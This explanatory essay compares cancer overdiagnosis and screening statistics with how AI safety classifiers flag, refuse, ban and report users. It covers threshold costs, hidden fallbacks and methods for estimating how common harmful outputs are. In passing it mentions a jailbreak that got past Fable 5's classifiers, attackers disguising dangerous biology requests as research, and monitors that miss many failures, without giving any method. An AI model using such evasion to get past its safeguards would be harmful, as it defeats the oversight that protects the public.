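An overdiagnosed case counts as a true positive in the positive predictive value (PPV), because the biopsy confirms the cancer. Suppose a scan flags 200 people and biopsies find cancer in 100 of them, for a PPV of 50%. A sharper scanner finds the same 100 cancers plus 100 tiny ones that would never have caused harm, with no additional false alarms. The PPV rises to 67% (200 of 300) and the measured sensitivity also rises, but the extra detections don't extend anyone's life.

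Following the patients doesn't settle the matter either, because doctors treat most of the cancers they find, and a treated patient who stays well may have been cured or may never have been in danger. Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in Health Policy* that nobody can observe how a woman's tumour would have developed if screening hadn't caught it.

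Researchers can still detect overdiagnosis in a whole population. Suppose 1,000 people have regular screening for ten years and a similar 1,000 don't. By then, doctors have diagnosed 60 cancers in the screened group and 40 in the other. Some of the 20 extra cancers are dangerous ones that would have caused symptoms later, but screening found them early. Screening then stops, and after another ten years the totals are 80 and 70. The remaining excess of 10 is the estimate of overdiagnosis, whereas counting only the first ten years would have given an estimate of 20.

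Daysal and colleagues used a different comparison for Denmark, which introduced breast screening for most women aged 50 to 69 between 2007 and 2010. The yearly rate of tumours of at least 2 cm then fell by 41 per 100,000 women, while the rate of smaller tumours rose by 99. If every extra small tumour would otherwise have grown large, the fall would have matched the rise. The difference is 58, so they estimated that 59% of the extra small tumours were overdiagnosed. Those overdiagnosed tumours are a much smaller share of all breast cancers. The estimate assumes that rates would have stayed the same without screening, and it would be too high if some of the small tumours would have grown large after the study ended.

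### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme didn't cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans of it became common (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*). The rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate, while deaths from the disease had stayed stable (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014, *New England Journal of Medicine*). Tumours under 2 cm made up 94% of the increase in diagnoses between 1999 and 2008, according to a *BMJ* study summarised in MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*.

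The pattern across income groups makes it unlikely that diagnoses rose mainly because the disease became more common while better treatment kept deaths level. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that richer Koreans had more thyroid screening, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery, while poorer Koreans were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, richer people had fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths. This evidence is observational. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review that also considers obesity and pollution as causes of the worldwide rise, notes that no randomised trial has shown that thyroid screening works.

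Of the 434,228 diagnosed patients whom Kim and colleagues studied, 90% had all or part of the thyroid removed, and 92% took thyroid hormone for more than three months. Complications of the surgery include paralysed vocal cords and damage to the glands that control calcium, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

In 2014 a group of Korean doctors appealed to the public in print and on television to stop screening for thyroid cancer, as MDedge's *Thyroid cancer overdiagnosis reaches beyond affluent regions* recounts. Kim and colleagues put the rate of diagnosis at 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 and 50.6 in 2015, a fall of 45%. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* shows that the fall began in 2012, two years before the public debate. The doctors' protest, which people often credit for the fall, may have sped it up but can't have started it.

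The fall in diagnoses also changed the statistics on the remaining patients. Thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients a year among people diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. If doctors had only stopped diagnosing harmless cancers, the same deaths would be spread over 45% fewer patients, and the rate would rise to about 1.4. Short follow-up probably explains some of the remaining increase, because the data ended in 2019 and the most aggressive thyroid cancers kill quickly. Kim and colleagues warn that doctors may also be missing some high-risk patients, but they cite earlier studies in which thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population kept falling.

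A company that raises its classifier's threshold should likewise expect the remaining flags to be more serious on average.

### Twenty-three years of prostate screening

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) measured both benefit and overdiagnosis. It randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69, in eight countries, to be invited for repeated PSA blood tests or not. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group and diagnoses were 30% higher.

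| | After 16 years | After 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited for each death prevented | 628 | 456 |
| Extra men diagnosed for each death prevented | 18 | 12 |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Extra men diagnosed per 1,000 men invited | about 29 | about 27 |

Without screening, doctors would have diagnosed the man whose life it saves later, and he would have died of his cancer, so he isn't one of the twelve extra men. The twelve would have gone at least 23 years without a diagnosis. Most of them were probably overdiagnosed, since men who joined the trial in their sixties would now be in their eighties or nineties. The ratio improved between 16 and 23 years mainly because screening had prevented more deaths. The number of extra diagnoses hardly fell.

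Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* adds that men in the screening group were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a low-risk cancer and 44% less likely to be diagnosed with a high-risk one. So screening led to overdiagnosis in many men but also saved some lives. Deaths in Korea showed no sign of a comparable benefit.

False positives were a separate problem from overdiagnosis. According to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*, 28% of screened men had at least one positive test, but only 24% of the biopsies found cancer. A biopsy that finds no cancer can't have overdiagnosed anyone, though the article presents these figures as an illustration of overdiagnosis. A more specific test for cancer would spare many men a biopsy but wouldn't prevent any overdiagnosis. A test that passes over low-risk cancers, such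 as an MRI before the biopsy, can reduce both unnecessary biopsies and overdiagnosis.

### Monitoring instead of treating

Doctors can also reduce the harm of overdiagnosis without changing the test. The British ProtecT trial gave PSA tests to 82,429 men between 1999 and 2009 and found 2,664 with cancer that hadn't spread beyond the prostate. It randomly assigned 1,643 of them to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months for a year and then every six to twelve months. Doctors reviewed a man's case if his PSA level rose by at least 50% within a year. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report the 15-year results.

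| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Eventually had surgery or radiotherapy | 61.1% | 90.4% | 92.5% |

Nearly four in ten of the monitored men avoided surgery and radiotherapy, with no clear difference in deaths. That spared them the risk of damage to urinary and sexual function, which Cancer World reports can last up to 12 years. Every man in the trial still had a cancer diagnosis, so monitoring did not reduce overdiagnosis.

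Cancer spread in about twice as many of the monitored men. The trial also had only 45 deaths from prostate cancer, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from surgery. Still, it shows that many patients can safely delay treatment until there is evidence that their cancer is growing.

### How correct flags can do net harm

AI companies usually define a violation by what a request asks for or what an answer could enable. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes its cybersecurity category as requests that could enable harm, "such as malware or exploit development". A student who wants exploit code to practise on an old laptop and a criminal who wants it for an attack may send identical requests. Both can break the rule, much as a pathologist identifies cancer by how the cells look and can't be sure how they will behave.

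The next premise is that a more sensitive classifier mostly adds milder violations. Blatant requests tend to get high scores, so a company already catches them and gains borderline cases when it lowers the threshold. Small tumours accounted for most of Korea's extra diagnoses for a similar reason. But the premise is less secure for AI than for cancer screening because attackers can deliberately hide what they are doing. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous biology tasks as ordinary research, so some of the extra flags may be grave cases with low scores. A company could find out by having experts grade the severity of the extra flags, but Anthropic gave no such breakdown for its changes to Fable 5's classifiers.

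Every action also burdens harmless users in some way. A company can therefore catch more real violations and leave people worse off. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 exchanges that all break the policy, and 10 of the answers would have helped someone do harm. A more sensitive version flags 2,000 exchanges, which also all break the policy, and 11 of the answers would have helped someone do harm. As in the earlier examples, stopping a harmful answer counts as a benefit of 500 and a needless refusal as a harm of 1. A needless fallback counts as a harm of 0.1 and a needless ban as a harm of 20.

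| | First classifier | More sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that correctly match the policy | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers that would have contributed to harm | 10 | 11 |
| PPV by the policy's definition | 100% | 100% |
| Net gain with a fallback | 4,901 | 5,301 |
| Net gain with a refusal | 4,010 | 3,511 |
| Net gain with a ban | −14,800 | −34,280 |

The more sensitive classifier is better if the company falls back to a weaker model when a request is flagged, and worse if it refuses the request. Bans do more harm than good with either classifier, unless each ban also prevents a lot of later misuse. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that the weaker model can't give the harmful help.

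A classifier's training target also affects how much overdiagnosis it causes. Daysal and colleagues trained one model to predict which Danish women would have an abnormal mammogram and another to predict which would have an invasive tumour. The models were almost equally good at their own tasks, with areas under the curve of 0.625 and 0.629. But when each model was used to choose high-risk women for screening, the estimated rate of overdiagnosis was 61% with the first and 32% with the second. Screening the women chosen by the second model also prevented a larger share of large tumours (31% against 16%).

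A safety classifier trained on examples of policy violations is more like the model that predicts abnormal mammograms. To train one on actual harm, a company would have to know what people did with the answers, and it almost never finds out.

### Checking whether a weaker model could have helped

Companies can look for overdiagnosis in a single case by sending the same request to other models and checking whether the flagged model's answer would have added anything to theirs. Doctors can't make a similar comparison, because they have no second copy of the patient in whom to leave the tumour untreated.

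The Amazon jailbreak is the clearest example of a classifier miss that resembles a harmless cancer that screening fails to find. The classifier missed Fable 5's outputs, but Anthropic found in June 2026 that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce them. Catching them would therefore have denied an attacker very little.

Anthropic's decision to block the technique may still have been sensible, since the same trick might have worked for something more dangerous. But the export controls that followed Amazon's report gave Anthropic a strong reason to present the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic also doesn't say how much guidance the weaker models had, and reproducing a known result is usually easier than finding it.

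Checking whether weaker models can answer the same question also catches only some cases of overdiagnosis. If only Fable 5 can answer a question, the check makes blocking it look justified, even when the person asking would never misuse the answer and the block prevents no harm.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models ("capability gain"); how many kinds of attack it works for; how much effort it takes to turn into an attack; and how easily someone could discover it. Companies could grade flagged exchanges similarly, as pathologists grade tumours.

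### When mild violations matter

A mild violation may be the first visible sign of a serious plan. ProtecT gives this objection some support. Of the 104 men whose cancer spread, 53 had the lowest grade of cancer at diagnosis. But most men in the trial had that grade, and the cancer spread in only about 4% of those who did, compared with 14% of the others. The grade helped predict spread but wasn't safe to rely on alone, so doctors kept testing the men they didn't treat.

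A company can likewise record mild hits and act if they form a pattern. OpenAI says that in difficult conversations about violence or self-harm, a user's intent is typically not clear from any single message. GPT-6 Astra can use a "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations. The drawback is that the company has to keep and examine sensitive conversations. Unlike the men in ProtecT, who had agreed to be monitored, a chatbot user may not know it is happening.

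A rare violation may also be catastrophic, and in biology the comparison with weaker models isn't reassuring, because Anthropic judged that they couldn't match Fable 5's help. That makes a lot of overdiagnosis worth accepting, but the correct flags will include some very valuable work. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can't easily distinguish that kind of research from weapons work by its content.

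A wrong refusal is far less harmful than unnecessary surgery, because the user can usually rephrase the question or go elsewhere, while removing a thyroid is permanent. This is the best argument for sensitive classifiers, but it depends on the company keeping the consequences of a flag light. A ban or a visit from the police can change someone's life.

### Matching the action to the evidence

The cost rule gives a different threshold for each action. In the table, the benefit of stopping harm stays at 500, and the values for the harm each action does to a harmless user are invented.

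| Action | What a harmless user loses | Cost | Chance of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | A better answer | 0.1 | 1 in 5,001 |
| Pause until the user edits the request or changes model | Time, and sometimes the whole task | 1 | 1 in 501 |
| Limits on the account | Many later answers | 5 | 1 in 101 |
| Ban | All further use of the account | 20 | 1 in 26 |
| Report to the police | Privacy, and possibly freedom | 1,000 | 2 in 3 |

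"Harm" in the last column means real-world harm, not a policy violation. Suppose a classifier puts the probability that an exchange breaks the policy at 90%, but only 1 in 100 such violations would contribute to harm. The chance of harm is then 0.9%, which is high enough to justify a fallback or a pause but slightly too low to justify limits on the account. A company that used the 90% figure instead would wrongly conclude that it had enough evidence for a police report.

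The benefit differs from row to row. A ban can stop a whole series of harmful answers, and a police report can prevent an attack. If preventing an attack is worth a million, a report is justified at a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The company also has to consider whether a lighter action would do the same, since there is little reason to ban someone if a fallback already removes the danger.

Even a fallback can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that allow a fallback normally go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but after a false alarm the user may get weaker answers for the rest of an afternoon's work. In Claude's own apps, Anthropic says, a blocked user can also edit the message and retry, or choose a weaker model. That takes longer than an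 automatic fallback but leaves the user in control.

OpenAI has announced another step between blocking an answer and limiting an account. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user keeps fixating on hurting someone (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

### Hidden safeguards and charges for blocked requests

The harm done by any of these actions also depends on whether the user knows about it. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it had safeguards against helping people develop rival AI models. If researchers used it to build an AI, it could switch to a less capable model without telling them. The day after launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible. The restriction stayed, so the change met only part of the criticism from AI researchers.

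Hidden safeguards make mistakes harder to find. A researcher who gets a poor answer may blame the model or spend days on a false lead, and won't report a false alarm they can't see. The company then gets fewer complaints and may conclude that its classifier is accurate. But secrecy also makes it harder for attackers to tell which wordings the classifier catches. When a fallback occurs, Anthropic now names the model that answered, which attackers can see too.

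Anthropic makes such probing more expensive by charging for some blocked requests. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the user pays if the category is biology, the development of rival AI models, or attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity or general harms. Anthropic says it chose the three charged categories because it measured few false positives in them as of September 2026. If the model has already started to answer, the user pays for the text so far in any category.

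Charging for refusals only where errors are rare is a sensible way to match a consequence to the evidence, but Anthropic doesn't publish the figures behind it. It refers to low volumes of false positives in its developer guide and to low false-positive rates on its help page. Neither measure gives the share of charged refusals that are wrong, which matters most to someone who gets a bill. Suppose 10 of a million requests break the biology policy, and the classifier catches all of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 of the others. About 100 harmless requests would lead to a charge, along with the 10 violations, so about 91% of the charges would be mistakes.

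The rule also can't protect users from overdiagnosis. In August, Anthropic said Fable 5 still blocked dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a vaccine researcher's request counts as dual-use work, the flag is correct under the policy, so it isn't a false positive and can lead to a charge. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that beneficial life sciences work can trigger the biology category.

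### When to call the police

A report to the police is harder to undo than a ban, because the company can't control what the police do with it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's systems in 2025 passed conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could contact the police if they found an imminent threat.

In June 2025, one of these systems flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada. Reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it for breaking the policy on violence, but didn't tell the police. More than seven months later, the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as Global News reports. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company hadn't seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*,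 by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police.

OpenAI has loosened its criteria, and reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary says that OpenAI would report the same account today. In a letter dated February 26, 2026, O'Leary says the company changed the criteria "several months ago", which would put the change before the shooting, although Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presents it as a promise made afterward. After the shooting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police released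 the name.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

One terrible miss doesn't show where the threshold should be. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year look as worrying as the missed account did in June 2025, and five of their owners will go on to attack someone. If OpenAI reports them all, police will investigate 1,999 harmless people for each future attacker. Many people would accept that if an investigation meant a short, polite visit, but fewer would if it often meant an armed raid or weeks in a cell. OpenAI has argued that too many reports could distress young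 people if officers arrive unannounced.

Public pressure will probably also lower the threshold. After an attack, the public can see that the company failed to report the attacker. But when the police question a harmless person, there may be no way to show that they were harmless, and the case can even look like a success. For the same reason, cancer patients whose tumours would never have hurt them may believe that screening saved their lives.

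OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they helped disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. In one case OpenAI cites, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the child. His lawyer denies he is guilty and says investigators received only his side of the conversation. The report may have saved the child's life, but we can't tell from this case alone.

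OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of its reports about violence. Much of the reported material is illegal in itself, so a reviewer can confirm the offence from the content alone. A report about possible violence usually depends on a prediction of what someone will do, which creates a risk of overdiagnosis.

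In principle, OpenAI could estimate overdiagnosis from its change of criteria, much as Daysal and colleagues used the start of screening in Denmark. If reports rose and attacks by users didn't fall, most of the extra reports would probably concern people who were never going to attack anyone. Attacks are so rare that this comparison would take many years. OpenAI could check sooner by recording what investigators found after each report and comparing those findings before and after the change. It has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including such findings.

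## Estimating how common harmful outputs are

A company's safety report could also give the share of exchanges that its classifiers flagged. This can be very different from the share that were harmful, though readers might take them to be the same. Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million exchanges, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. It therefore flags 0.109% of exchanges, about eleven times the share that are harmful.

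### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate. Every flag is either correct or a false alarm, so:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI judges, language models that grade the output of other models. In the example, the numerator is 0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.0000899. Dividing it by the denominator, 0.899, gives 0.0001, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

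But the company never knows its error rates exactly. The next table shows the formula's results for the same flag rate when the company's estimate of one error rate is slightly wrong.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −0.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.10% | 70% | 1.3 in 10,000 |

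An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible for a rate. An error of 20 percentage points in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. About 92% of the flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts one number from another that is only slightly larger, and a small error in either can exceed the difference.

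### Sampling variance

Suppose the company measures the flag rate q on n exchanges, the false-positive rate f on n₀ exchanges that experts have labelled harmless, and the sensitivity s on n₁ that they have labelled harmful. If the samples are independent and π is the true rate, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

[q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f) ÷ n₀ + π² × s(1 − s) ÷ n₁] ÷ (s − f)²

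The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. In the example, each measurement contributes the following:

| Measurement | Sample | Standard error from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,000,000 exchanges | 0.37 in 10,000 |
| False-positive rate | 100,000 harmless exchanges | 1.11 in 10,000 |
| Sensitivity | 1,000 harmful exchanges | 0.01 in 10,000 |

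The combined standard error is 1.17 in 10,000, which is larger than the true rate. Even if the company knew the flag rate and sensitivity exactly, it would need about 12 million labelled harmless exchanges to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix of labelled cases that gives the shortest confidence interval. For this example, the variance formula implies about 1,050 harmless cases for every harmful one. A test set that is half harmful, which is common in AI safety, would waste nearly half its labels.

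The formula's denominator is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, a measure of test quality known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. If J is 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the flag rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

The correction works much better for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and correctly cleared 129 of 137 harmless ones, which gave a corrected rate of 26.5%. The change was small mainly because misses (4.6% of all skills) and false alarms (4.3%) nearly cancelled out,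 although the paper credits the classifier's high specificity. If only 1% of skills were vulnerable, the same classifier would flag 6.6%. Because the validation set is small, the corrected rate also has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, far more than the 0.4-point correction.

A low flag rate can be just as misleading as a high one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one test the judge flagged nothing, in which case the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. The paper presents that range as a rough illustration because the judge's sensitivity was measured per failure pattern, while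 flags apply to single conversation turns.

### Reading the flags instead

There is a cheaper way to deal with false alarms. The classifier in the example flags only about 1,090 exchanges in a million, so experts can read them all and count the harmful ones. The true rate is then:

true rate = flag rate × PPV ÷ sensitivity

The experts would find about 90 harmful exchanges, give or take 9 or 10 by chance. If the sensitivity is known to be 90%, the standard error is about a tenth of the true rate. Reaching that precision would otherwise take 12 million labels. At five minutes per exchange, reading all the exchanges they review would take about 91 hours.

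The false-positive rate no longer matters, but the company still needs the sensitivity, and it can't get that from flagged exchanges alone.

### Verification bias

Medicine has the same difficulty because doctors usually biopsy only people who test positive. Suppose 10,000 people take a test, and 100 of them have cancer. The test is positive for 80 people with cancer and 500 without it. Doctors biopsy all 580, plus 200 people who tested negative but have other reasons for concern, and find 2 cancers among the 200. If researchers count only people who had a biopsy, they will calculate that the test caught 80 of 82 cancers, a sensitivity of 98%. The true figure is 80%, because the test also missed 18 people with cancer who never had a biopsy.

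This is called verification bias, and it also makes specificity look far too low. Of the 698 people whose biopsies found no cancer, only 198 (28%) had tested negative, while the true specificity is 95%.

Researchers can avoid the bias by checking everyone, as the PROMIS study of prostate MRI did when it gave all 576 men a thorough biopsy. They can also check a random sample of people with negative results and scale up the number of cancers found.

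An AI company can make the same mistake when it builds a test set from past cases. OpenAI tested its coding monitor on 21 transcripts that staff had rated severe, and the monitor also rated them as high severity in 97.6% of runs. If staff read those transcripts because an earlier monitor had flagged them, the figure probably overstates what share of severe cases the coding monitor would catch in ordinary traffic.

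### Interval cancers and random labels

Screening programmes can't biopsy thousands of healthy people, so they wait to see which cancers appear after screening, called interval cancers, and compare them with the cancers found at screening. The MASAI trial used this method to calculate a sensitivity of 74% for standard double reading.

This method's estimate of sensitivity has errors in both directions. Some interval cancers began after the mammogram, so counting them as missed makes the estimate too low. Some cancers that were missed grow too slowly to appear before the next appointment, and leaving them out makes it too high. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise it, because each counts as a detection but would never have become an interval cancer if the test had missed it.

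AI companies have a much weaker version of this evidence. A woman with a growing tumour will eventually see a doctor, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon has strong reasons not to report it. Reported jailbreaks, such as Amazon's of Fable 5, show that a classifier can miss something, but not how often it does.

The best substitute is for experts to label a random sample of the exchanges that the classifier didn't flag. If a share m of all unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n. So if experts label 300,000 exchanges and find none harmful, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful.

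In the example, that would be just enough to show that the classifier's sensitivity is at least 90%, because it catches 9 harmful exchanges in every 100,000 and the labels would show that it misses at most 1. But 300,000 labels at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or around 14 years of work for one person. The classifier could also still miss up to 1,000 harmful answers in every 100 million exchanges.

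The experts also have to be extremely reliable. If they mislabelled 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, they would report about 30 false misses. A second reading of each reported miss would remove most of these errors, but it wouldn't catch harmful exchanges that the first reader failed to recognise.

### Two-phase sampling

A company can learn far more from the same number of labels if it uses the classifier's scores to choose which exchanges experts read. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. The company first scores every exchange cheaply and sorts them into groups, or strata, by score. Experts then label a random sample from each group, with a larger share from the riskier groups.

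Suppose the company has a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and can afford 10,000 labels.

| Score | Exchanges | Harmful | Exchanges labelled | Harmful found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 1,090 | 90 | 1,090 | 90 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 8 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Low | 978,910 | 2 | 3,910 | 0.01 |

To estimate the total, the company scales up the number of harmful exchanges found in each group. Experts read a quarter of the middle group, so each harmful exchange they find there counts as 4. Each one they find in the low group counts as 250. The standard error of the total is about 23. If 10,000 labels were spread evenly over all traffic, experts would find one harmful exchange on average, and the standard error would be about 100. Matching the two-phase design's standard error would take about 16 times as many labels.

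However, the estimate from a single sample can be far from the average. In 124 samples out of 125, experts find no harmful exchanges in the low group and the estimate is close to 98. In the remaining one, they find a harmful exchange there and the estimate jumps to about 350. Even finding none in 3,910 labels is consistent with up to about 750 harmful exchanges in the low group. The design is very good at counting the kinds of harm that the classifier partly recognises, but it provides little information about attacks that the classifier scores as clearly harmless.

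*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a version of this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. A post's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that even the safest-looking posts can be selected. It then weights each sampled post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a post that was a hundred times as likely to be picked as another counts a hundredth as much.

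For the same number of labels, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with a badly degraded risk score, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Relying more heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power in the simulation, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, probably because a violating post with a low score then had a very large weight.

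A language model does most of Pinterest's labelling, so its errors affect the estimate. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violating, about half of the views it labels as violating are false positives. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random part of each day's sample to estimate the model's error rates. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, a company following that rule could skip the correction only if its labeller wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 100,000 harmless exchanges.

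They also treat sudden rises as suspect, because false alarms raise the estimate for a rare problem much more than misses lower it. Specialists check the posts that most affect the result before the company accepts that a rise is real.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts with expert labels from a random sample and uses an AI judge's verdicts on all traffic to make the estimate more precise. This is prediction-powered inference. A refined version called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* sets out, uses this formula:

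estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in all traffic − judge's flag rate in the sample)

The term in brackets corrects for an unlucky sample. Suppose experts label 100,000 randomly chosen exchanges and find 10 harmful ones, a rate of 0.010%. If the judge flags 0.120% of the sample but only 0.109% of all traffic, the sample probably contains slightly too many risky exchanges, and the estimate should come down. λ sets how far. When λ is zero, the company ignores the judge, and when it is one, the company subtracts the full difference, as in the original version of the method.

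Subtracting the full difference here would give an estimate of −0.001%. The analyst should instead choose the λ that minimizes the variance. For a judge with the example's error rates, that λ is about 0.08, close to the judge's PPV, and the estimate becomes 0.009%.

The judge helps more when harmful exchanges are common. If 30% of exchanges were harmful and the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the method would cut the variance by about 60%, so 1,000 expert labels would give as precise an estimate as about 2,500 without the judge. In the example with 1 harmful exchange in 10,000, it cuts the variance by only 7%, even though the judge's false-positive rate is a hundred times lower. Setting λ to one in that example would make the variance ten times larger than ignoring the judge. For rare harms, using the scores to choose what the experts read is much more useful.

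*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative formula based on constrained maximum likelihood and also describes an "efficient influence function" estimator. This estimator replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the share of exchanges given that verdict that experts labelled harmful, then corrects the total using the labelled sample. For yes-or-no labels and large samples, it is equivalent to PPI++. None of these formulas can make up for a labelled sample with very few harmful exchanges.

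### Signs of psychosis and suicidal planning in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common three rare problems are. The estimates describe the state of users rather than harmful answers, but measuring the rate of harmful answers poses the same statistical difficulty.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
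|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For every 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 with signs of suicidal planning. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

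OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates, says they "may change materially", and warns that small differences in how it measures rare events can have a large effect. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

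The paper doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity or false-positive rate, or whether the estimates were corrected for them. Its figure of 0.01% of messages matches the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example. If that figure is an uncorrected flag rate, a false-positive rate of 0.01% could account for all of it, and the true rate could be close to zero. If the classifier has a high threshold for flagging and misses most cases, the true rate could be several times higher.

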